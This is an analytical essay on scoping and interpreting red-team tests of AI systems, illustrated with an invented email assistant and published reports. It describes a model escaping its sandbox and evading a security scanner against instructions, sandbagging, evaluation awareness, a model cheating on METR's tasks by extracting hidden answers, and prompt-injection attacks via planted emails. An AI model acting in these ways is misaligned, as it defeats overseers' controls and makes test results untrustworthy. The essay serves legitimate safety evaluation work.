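A failure that others can reproduce is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose a tester in the invented launch hides an instruction in an email, the assistant makes a payment, and a colleague repeats the test with the same result. The company can then conclude, without estimating c, that the assistant has that flaw, even if the threat model was poor or the tester was looking for something else.

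The reviewer does need a threat model to decide how much the failure matters. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point to a standard test question, how to build a bomb. Related information is available on Wikipedia and even in popular fiction. A tester who gets a model to answer has shown that its safeguards are brittle, since developers say their models should refuse, but safety researchers don't necessarily find the answer itself alarming.

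This problem affects much of the research. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by the kind of risk each one studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks the group considers unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information or help with phishing. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. The line between the two kinds is debatable (the group calls it a spectrum), but for most of these papers a successful attack doesn't show whether anyone would be worse off.

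A threat model can make a failure look more or less serious. Suppose a tester gets the invented assistant to write a rude poem about one of the user's suppliers. The failure is real, but none of the company's three threats makes it important. Now suppose text in an incoming email gets the assistant to add a cheerful closing line to its reply. On its own, that is even more trivial than the poem, but T1 begins the same way, with the assistant treating an outsider's text as an instruction. A reviewer who knows the T1 route would want to find out straight away whether the same weakness extends to payments.

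A failure may also matter less if the tester had far more attempts and feedback than a real outsider would get. The company still has a flaw to fix, but it may not need to delay the launch if no one is likely to publish the attack.

### A gap in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where the scope of testing left out a condition of use, namely how long the model works without a person. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. When the company gave some of its staff monitored access, it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

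OpenAI doesn't list what those evaluations covered, but it suggests that evaluations intended for models that work over shorter periods can miss what a long-running model does. It also says many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden and asking the user if it is sensitive. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, so evaluators with those models in mind had less reason to study what happens when a model keeps trying for an hour.

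In one internal exercise, OpenAI told the new model to share its results only in the company's chat system. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which asked participants to post results on a public site. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to keep it from outside systems. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

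Neither incident involved an attacker, so both resemble T3 in the invented launch. A company could have listed T3, tested it on ten-minute tasks and still learned little about a model that works for days. Task length therefore belongs in the scope, and leaving it out reduces c even when the threat is listed.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four additions:

- New evaluations based on the failures it had seen.
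- Further training, partly because the model was worse at remembering its instructions over long runs.
- A monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work, and can pause it and alert the user.
- Better ways for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had stepped in.

To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The replay is decent evidence that OpenAI dealt with the problems it had found, although OpenAI gives no counts and the model doesn't always act the same way when a situation is replayed. But it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI replayed only situations from failures it already knew about.

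The company seems to accept this. It writes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that testing must be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause. That approach is reasonable, but it works best when a company can start with a small group it can monitor. It offers much less protection to a developer that publishes its weights on the first day.

### Arguing that the list is complete

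OpenAI found the gap in its threat model through use of the model. A company that wants to rely on a clean test result before release has to argue that the gaps in its threat model are small, and most companies don't state that argument. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 presents it as a separate claim under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient".

The claim comes from the part of the report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which covers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight pathways to such harm, including a model holding back effort on safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code for future models to use, copying itself out of the company's control, and undermining decisions in a major government.

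Anthropic then divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts. The first would come from misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of the eight pathways, and most of the report's argument is about this part. The second would come from misalignment that a person or another model deliberately engineered. The third would come from misalignment that arises naturally but follows a pathway that isn't on the list, and the sufficiency claim is that this part is low.

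It makes sense to argue for this separately, because even strong evidence that Anthropic's monitors would catch a model copying itself shows nothing about a ninth pathway. In the formula, the sufficiency claim serves as an argument that c is high. But Anthropic is estimating expected harm, so the claim could also be true if the missing pathways were numerous but mild.

The direct support for the claim is thin. Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with eight pathways, but even careful work can miss some. Still, the effort was considerable. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot version, which covered Claude Opus 4, took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine "representative" pathways. A list of representative examples can help with an unlisted pathway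 if the safeguards against a listed one would also stop it.

Anthropic also makes arguments that don't depend on the list. In the pilot, it was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. If so, the model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any route, listed or not. These arguments lower p without changing c. Anthropic found them reassuring but not "sufficient on their own", and went on to analyse the pathways individually. In the August report, it similarly argues that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Finding no such evidence is then a reason to think the risk is low, but only if the company is looking where the evidence would appear.

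Anthropic has also acknowledged that its assessment could be wrong. Its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview included a section on other pathways and another on observations that could change the assessment. By August, it had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its estimate after the incidents, but the revision also suggests that its earlier analysis was a little too optimistic.

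Outsiders could test the sufficiency claim better than the company can. They could write their own list of serious threats before seeing the company's and then compare the two. If the outsiders name ten threats and the company's list includes six of them, 60% is a first estimate of coverage. It is probably too high, since specialists in one field tend to miss the same threats, but it doesn't come from the people who wrote the company's list. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web noted that it had not asked for one.

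### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues made the best-known version of a harsher complaint in January 2024. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible AI risk comes close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They accepted, though, that companies might use red teaming effectively in private.

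Their evidence came partly from six exercises from the early years of language-model testing. Five tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth took place at DEF CON. The aims were often as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. The teams hoped broad aims would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same area because it was easy to get harmful output there. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of their findings. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, and none ended in a decision not to release the model.

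This last finding is less damning than it sounds, because Feffer's group searched public reports and news stories for its cases, and a company that abandons a model after testing has little reason to publish a report about it. Repairing a flaw and then launching can also be the right decision. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can hold a model back, though the pause followed incidents in internal use and OpenAI later restored limited access. The group's complaint about scope has held up best. Feffer and colleagues called red teaming an unstructured procedure with undefined scope, and said reports should name the significant areas of risk that testers knowingly left untested.

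They also proposed a list of questions for companies to answer before, during and after a test. Which version of the model is the team testing, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model, and why did the team choose this weakness over others? How much risk is acceptable? Do the testers' resources match those of a real adversary? A company that answers these questions has to say more than that it "red-teamed" its product. The invented company would have to say that it tested three named threats against a particular version of the assistant and left out insider tampering, so anyone who thinks the omission is serious could object.

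That deals with the vagueness, which is a large part of the criticism, but it doesn't widen the scope of the test. Even if a company describes a narrow test honestly, a clean result still leaves a 34% chance of a serious flaw when c is 0.3. The company can list only the omissions it knows about. Before the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about a kind of failure it had not yet seen.

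Open-ended testing can find some problems that a written scope leaves out, but Feffer and colleagues warn that vague instructions can also produce findings with little relevance to real use.

Writing down the scope does even less to address power and incentives. Feffer's group worried that conflicting interests might keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that an outside team might recommend it but be unable to enforce it. A company that chooses its own scope can choose the threats it expects to handle well. A reviewer may spot this in a written scope, but still needs the authority to ask for another test.

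The criticism that red teaming is theatre applies much more strongly to clean results than to failures. In all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so even badly scoped tests gave developers something to fix. But the tests gave much less support to the claim that the model was now safe.

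## Turning the threat model into a test plan

A threat model lists dangers but doesn't specify how to test for them. The company still has to decide which version of the system the testers get, who attacks it, for how long, and which result would stop the launch. If it makes these choices carelessly, it can pick the right threat and still learn very little about it. Each choice depends mainly on one or two fields of the threat model.

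| Choice in the test plan | Fields that guide it |
|---|---|
| Version tested: near-final or final, model or whole product | Route |
| Safeguards on or off | Safeguards assumed |
| What testers can see and know | Access |
| Expert people or automated attackers | Resources and skill |
| Fixed prompts or attackers who adapt | Access, especially the number of tries |
| Hours for each threat | Harm; what would happen without the system |
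| When to stop, and what blocks the release | Actor, aim, resources and skill |

The invented company has 400 tester-hours for testing its email assistant. It gives 220 to T1 (the planted email), 60 to T2 (the phishing request) and 120 to T3 (the assistant exceeding its authority).

### Starting from the claim

Before making any of these choices, the company needs to know what it hopes to be able to say afterwards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which offers advice to outside testers, matches the setup of a test to the claim it should support:

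- To claim that a model can or can't do something, testers need the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly put together.
- To claim that one model outperforms another, they need the same tasks, scoring and budget for both.
- To claim that safeguards hold, they need the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary, within a defined budget.

The setup includes the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. The budget can matter as much as the harness. It limits how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model can read and write. In one cyber exercise, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI therefore asks testers to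 report such a score as a lower bound.

Budgets affect safeguard tests too. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that applied the pattern throughout long tasks. A test with simple typed prompts would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting. But OpenAI warns that too generous a budget can make a problem look likelier or more severe than it is. A properly completed "resources and skill" field is the natural place to find the right budget.

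For T1 and T2, the invented company wants to claim that its safeguards hold. T3 fits none of OpenAI's three claims. OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change what the model does wrong. The company therefore has less guidance for T3 and should expect to spend some of the 120 hours working out how to test for it.

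### Which version, with which safeguards

Ahmad and colleagues compare the kinds of access that OpenAI has given outside testers. An early model without safeguards helps a developer judge how much protection to add, but it is often awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Adding some safeguards lets testers test the model's refusals. Adding the rest brings the test closer to the real product, though the tested version may still lack the detection and enforcement that operate only after launch. Testing the released product is the most realistic, but by then the public is using it.

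Testers who start on a near-final version leave the developer weeks to fix what they find, but later changes may make some of their findings obsolete. It seems sensible to do exploratory testing on the near-final version and reserve enough hours to test the final one against the blocking criteria. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had received both early checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) and the final launch candidates.

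Whether testing the model alone is enough depends on the route. It isn't enough for T1, because it would leave out the mail filter and the payment. But testing only the whole product can hide which safeguard is stopping the attacks. If the filter catches every email the testers send, they don't learn whether the model would have resisted. So the company should turn the filter off for some of the T1 hours. If the assistant then pays readily, a reviewer would want to know that the product depends on one filter.

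Outside testers sometimes get both versions. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without safeguards (METR, 2026). It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. Lowering safeguards adds risk, so the test plan has to include containment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries during recent cyber evaluations at two outside partners.

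### What testers know

OpenAI may give its testers a description of the model, its known limits and its existing safeguards, along with the priority risks and instructions for recording what they find. Instructions for exploratory work are often open-ended, while more structured tests come with threat models written in advance. Access through an API suits large numbers of automated attempts, while testing in the consumer product shows more closely what users will experience.

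It is harder to decide how much to tell testers about the safeguards. Testers have less time than real attackers, who face no deadline, and inside knowledge can make up for this. But a tester who has read the filter's rules may succeed in a way that no outsider could. A good compromise is to let some testers look for attacks with inside knowledge, then have someone repeat any success with only an outsider's access to check whether the attack is realistic.

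The company should let T1 testers see the assistant's responses. An outsider probably can't see how a victim's assistant reacts, but anyone can open an account, so a determined outsider could practise on an assistant of their own. The threat model describes the T1 outsider as having no account, and the company should correct that entry.

### People or machines

Ahmad and colleagues choose testers to suit the threat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias than with the scientific and cyber risks of GPT-4, so it needed different testers. Languages and regional knowledge also matter. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, cite a Chinese-language test set that exposed deep weaknesses English-centred sets had missed. If the invented company's users get invoices in Spanish, some of the planted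 emails should be in Spanish.

Expert testing is slow and expensive, and testers don't all work the same way. Spending days with disturbing material may also harm them, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. As models improve, it takes more expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous, so fewer people are suitable. Some of those people also stand to benefit, in their research or business, from seeing a model early.

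Automated attackers are much cheaper per attempt than human testers and can run whenever the system changes. They are best at producing variations on attacks a person has already found. In open-ended testing of DALL-E 3, people found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write many more requests like the ones that had exposed those gaps, and a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. Srivastava and colleagues are enthusiastic about automation but still favour a mix of automated and human testing, with people directing the work.

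The right mixture of people and software depends on the actor. The user in T2 has little skill but makes many attempts, which software can imitate well, so testers can spend most of the 60 hours choosing the requests and reading the results. T1 needs skilled people because someone has to invent an attack before others can copy it. T3 has no attacker. Its testers have to design long tasks with realistic obstacles and then judge what the assistant did, so knowledge of bookkeeping might help them more than hacking skill.

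### Fixed prompts or attackers who adapt

A big advantage of a fixed set of prompts is that testers can run it again. If the company changes the mail filter, it can find out the next day whether any of the old attacks have started working. It can also compare two versions of the assistant fairly, because both face identical attacks.

But an attacker who sees a refusal will try something else. Srivastava and colleagues describe research in which automatically generated tests exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of prompts did. In another study they review, the performance of filters varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, so a set that contains mostly one style could make a weak filter look strong. Developers may also unintentionally tune their safeguards to a set they know. And a general set may not fit the product. For example, Srivastava and colleagues say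 testers should attack a banking chatbot with prompts about banking.

For the invented launch, fixed sets are enough to check that a repair hasn't broken anything, but they can't show that a T1 attacker with a week to work would fail. The people testing for the 220 hours need to be free to change their approach after every attempt. Their successful attacks can then be added to the fixed set.

### Dividing the hours and deciding when to stop

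T1, the highest-ranked threat, gets more than half the hours. T3 gets twice as many as T2 because the company knows less about T3. The 60 hours for T2 should go mainly to testing large-scale, personalised messages. For T3, the assistant can run overnight without using up tester-hours, but someone has to prepare the tasks and read what it did.

The 220 hours for T1 allow five separate attempts of 40 hours each, with 20 hours left to repeat whatever works. Several attempts are much more likely to find a weakness than one. Suppose one skilled outsider in five could break the assistant within 40 hours. A single tester would then fail 80% of the time, while five testers working independently would all fail only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This assumes they don't share a blind spot. Testers who swap ideas from the first morning may find more in total, but their attempts are no longer independent.

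The three allocations add up to exactly 400 hours, which is a weakness in the plan because it leaves no time for open-ended testing. A reviewer could reasonably ask the company to set aside 20 or 30 hours for it, probably from T2.

Testers can stop when their allotted hours run out, when a result meets a blocking criterion, or when further work no longer turns up new kinds of failure. A fixed time limit is the easiest rule to administer, and it keeps the team from spending T3's hours on T1. Stopping at the first blocking result saves testing time, but the company may have to repair the product twice if another hour of testing would have revealed a second attack. Continuing until no new kinds of failure appear makes sense for exploration, although a team may also stop finding them because it is tired.

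After a blocking result, a reasonable plan is to keep testing until the weakness is understood, then save the remaining hours for the repaired version. Testers should record when each attack first succeeded, since time to first success can be a useful measure. If attacks are still succeeding more often as the hours run out, they should record that too.

### Wording a blocking criterion

The invented company's one blocking criterion is that T1 blocks the release if a skilled outsider obtains a repeatable unauthorised payment within 40 hours. The criterion specifies an outcome, an attacker and an amount of effort, and it would be much less useful if any of these were missing.

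The company's rule for stopping the release depends on what an attacker can achieve, so adding weak attacks to the test doesn't affect it. If the rule were instead "the release stops if more than 1% of attacks succeed", a team could get under 1% by adding a thousand weak attacks to the total. "The release stops if the assistant is not robust to prompt injection" would be too vague, because reviewers would disagree about when that had happened.

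Each part still needs a definition:

- **The outcome** is an unauthorised payment, so the company must write down which payments a user has authorised. "Repeatable" can't mean that the attack works every time. The assistant may respond differently to the same email, and an outsider who can write to thousands of users would be delighted with one success in twenty. It should mean that a colleague following the tester's notes gets another payment within an agreed number of tries.
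- **The attacker** is a skilled outsider. This means someone who can invent an attack, not only copy one. The plan should state what experience counts as skilled, because otherwise a company could pass by hiring beginners.
- **The effort** is 40 hours, about one working week. A higher number would make the criterion stricter, since more attacks would count against the release. A week is arguably too short for an attack that could reach 200,000 users, and the company should explain why it didn't choose a month.

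The company writes all this down before testing because people judge a result differently once they know how it will affect them. Suppose a tester gets a payment in hour 38, two days before the launch. Someone will point out that real criminals are less patient, someone else that the tester was unusually clever, and both may be sincere. It is better to discuss these points before testing, when nobody knows which side they will favour. If the discussion happens only after the payment, pressure to launch on time will probably decide the outcome.

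Meeting a blocking criterion should be enough to stop a release, but reviewers should also be able to stop it for any other serious result, including a payment in hour 45, because people know least about a system before they test it. For example, testers might discover that the assistant will send an outsider the user's entire mailbox, which doesn't meet the criterion because it involves no payment. If the company finds that the criterion was worded wrongly, it can change the wording, but it should keep the old version and record who changed it, why, and whether they had already seen the results.

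Having no criterion for T2 is defensible, since the assistant adds little to that threat. The omission is harder to defend for T3, because an unwanted payment costs the user money whether or not an attacker caused it.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that red teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company. That would remove the company's temptation to set an easy threshold and would suit severe risks that many models share. For a product as specific as this assistant, an outsider could at least review the threshold's wording before testing starts.

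### Days instead of months

The same number of tester-hours can take different amounts of calendar time. Ten people can work 400 hours in one week, while two people need five weeks. The one-week schedule leaves little time to repair anything and test it again.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had sharply cut testing time (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now got days for new models, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". Critics also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of finished models, and that it ran its more demanding tests, which involve extra training on specialised data, only on older and less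 capable models.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Both points have some merit. A modest update to a familiar model may not need six months of testing, and nobody has shown that six months was the right amount for GPT-4. But automation saves the most time on existing tests and much less on testing for threats that are new to a model. A company can also check whether a checkpoint is nearly identical to the final model by repeating a sample of its tests on the final version and publishing the differences.

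Allowing only a few days for testing would be especially bad for the invented company. A single 40-hour attempt on T1 takes a full working week, and someone has to try again after a repair. The company would need to schedule at least two such weeks before the review, plus time for the repair, or accept that it can use its criterion to stop the launch but not to show that a repair worked.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

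Outside testers notice things that a company's own staff overlook, and they have less reason to please the people who want to launch. But the company usually decides what the testers can see and often what they can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which at least lets readers take it into account.

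Outside researchers have also had little time on site. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They initially got two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

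In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
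- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

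Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce can also tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is probably its most valuable right, because it lets readers see where evidence is missing.

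Several safety researchers said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved in advance. The critics are right about the promise, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

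These assessments are also of limited use for a release review because they focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They might help with a threat like T3, but they aren't designed to show whether a stranger's email could make a finished product pay out money.

Rival companies can also test each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies ran their own misalignment tests on each other's models in 2025, with some external safeguards disabled. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, but these models were already public, so the findings came too late to inform the original launch decisions.

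AISI relies on voluntary agreements and can't force a company to hand over a model, even though a government tester sounds more independent. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the companies restored access after 17 days. By October the institute was testing Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it had said in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express reported. Seventeen days is longer than the whole testing period that some of OpenAI's testers described in 2025, so a developer that relies on AISI for part of its plan needs a backup tester.

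The invented company is too small to interest a government institute, but it could hire outsiders for two of the five T1 attempts. Their contract could guarantee them the full 40 hours each, the freedom to choose their own attacks, and the right to send their findings directly to the release review.

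## Checking that the test measured what it claims

Good testers with plenty of time can still produce a misleading result. A model may score low on a dangerous task because nobody tried hard enough to get a high score, behave well because it detected that it was being tested, or pass by cheating. The grader may mark answers wrongly, or the test environment may not match its description in the plan. A reviewer can check for all five problems without repeating the test, mostly by asking for material the testers already have, such as transcripts, settings and a sample of graded answers.

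### Weak elicitation

A low score on a capability evaluation may come from too few attempts, poor tools or a small budget rather than a limit on what the model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that all three underestimate their models' capabilities for this reason and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. It also says the companies rarely explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. A reviewer can get part of that explanation by asking the testers, before they have a score, which score would worry them.

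Developers sometimes admit that a test failed to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic found that it had "under-elicited" Claude Opus 4.6 in a test of how well the model could time harmful actions, badly enough to undermine its confidence in the result. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic had no alternative test, and recommends assuming that future models have the ability. That seems right for a severe risk, but for an ordinary product it is usually cheaper to rerun the test with more effort.

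A model can also deliberately hold back on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 considers that a person could instruct a model to do this, or that the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. thezvi objects that this relies on a model revealing the sandbagging in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. That may be true of current models, but it is a poor assumption to rely on indefinitely.

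Weak elicitation often leaves signs in the results. The score may still be rising at the largest budget tested, or the model may fail an easy task after solving a harder one of the same kind. A reviewer can ask for scores at two or more budgets and have someone read a dozen failed transcripts. If half the failures come from refusals or a crashed tool, the low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

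Testers can also try too little to get past a safeguard, for instance by sending one request and recording the refusal. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one example, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to each answer, and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

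This method suits T2 in the invented launch, because a user who wants phishing messages can rephrase after every refusal. But longer conversations give the assistant more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, about 18% of ten-reply conversations would include at least one harmful reply. The company can therefore compare two versions of its assistant only if the conversations are equally long.

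### Evaluation awareness

Apollo Research found low rates of deception when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but it could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025).

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's conclusion that good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. The models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it. Even if Anthropic's list of pathways to harm is sufficient, a model that recognises its tests could look safe on every one of them.

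The clearest sign of evaluation awareness is a remark in the model's chain of thought that the situation looks like a test. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model was unaware, since the chain of thought doesn't include everything that influences a model. Anthropic drew the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts with no mention of an evaluation in the model's output, but said this precaution was far from enough.

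If the assistant can tell when it is being tested, the measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose the invented assistant exceeds its authority in 2% of T3 tests. If it recognises half the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate in the others is 4%. If it recognises nine in ten, the rate is 20%. The share of transcripts in which it mentions a test gives a rough minimum for how many it recognises, but nobody knows the true share. If testers see no failures at all, they can't use this calculation to estimate how often the assistant fails when it doesn't recognise a test.

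Anthropic's main remedy is to make the tests realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure. It also intends to keep arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, such as evidence from monitoring models after deployment.

The invented company could run T3 in copies of real mailboxes, with their owners' consent, and repeat the same tasks in an obviously artificial mailbox. If the assistant behaves better in the artificial one, its awareness that it is being tested is probably affecting the results. If it behaves equally well in both, the company learns much less, because the assistant may have recognised both as tests.

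In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason about its test environment and noted overt bad behaviour, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents and would probably detect worse tendencies too. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

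METR argues that an ordinary pre-release test can't settle whether behavioural results are reassuring, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. Few release reviews have evidence from such access. Without it, a reviewer should treat a clean result on a behaviour test as only modest support for a launch.

### Cheating on the task

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing. It considers a model to have cheated if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating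 in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. The ranges are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| How METR scores cheating attempts | Task length completed half the time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
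| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does the work as set, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success may overestimate the model, because finding an answer isn't the same as writing the program. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

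METR judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on figures from the company being assessed.

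Cheating sometimes has little effect on a test score. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model solved 11 problems in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Where testers can close a leak, rerunning the affected tasks is much better than arguing about how to score them.

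Other signs of cheating include correct answers with no visible work behind them, success on tasks that experts thought impossible, and a sharp fall in score on fresh questions. Such a fall may mean that the old questions were in the model's training data, in which case the model may have recognised them without intending to cheat. Anthropic's November recommendations include using new and varied test material for this reason. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

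The reviewer should ask how testers defined cheating, how many attempts met the definition, and what the result would be under each way of scoring those attempts. Cheating can also be evidence of how the assistant behaves. If the invented assistant clears a backlog by marking unpaid invoices as paid, it has cheated on the task and probably also exceeded its authority, so the incident belongs in the T3 results.

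### Grading error

Testers can't read thousands of transcripts, so they often have another model judge them. Anthropic's recommendations warn that such judges may miss harmful information, or score answers higher for being longer or for coming from a model made by the same company as the judge. A judge may also rate harmful instructions as safe because they come with a warning.

Fixed scoring rules can also be wrong. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents describes a customer-service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. The loophole gave the user a better result than the expected solution, but the rules marked it as a failure.

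The main remedy is to have experts grade a sample and compare their grades with the automated ones. Anthropic advises reporting how often the two agree and considering a different model as the judge. However, a single agreement figure can be very misleading when harmful answers are rare.

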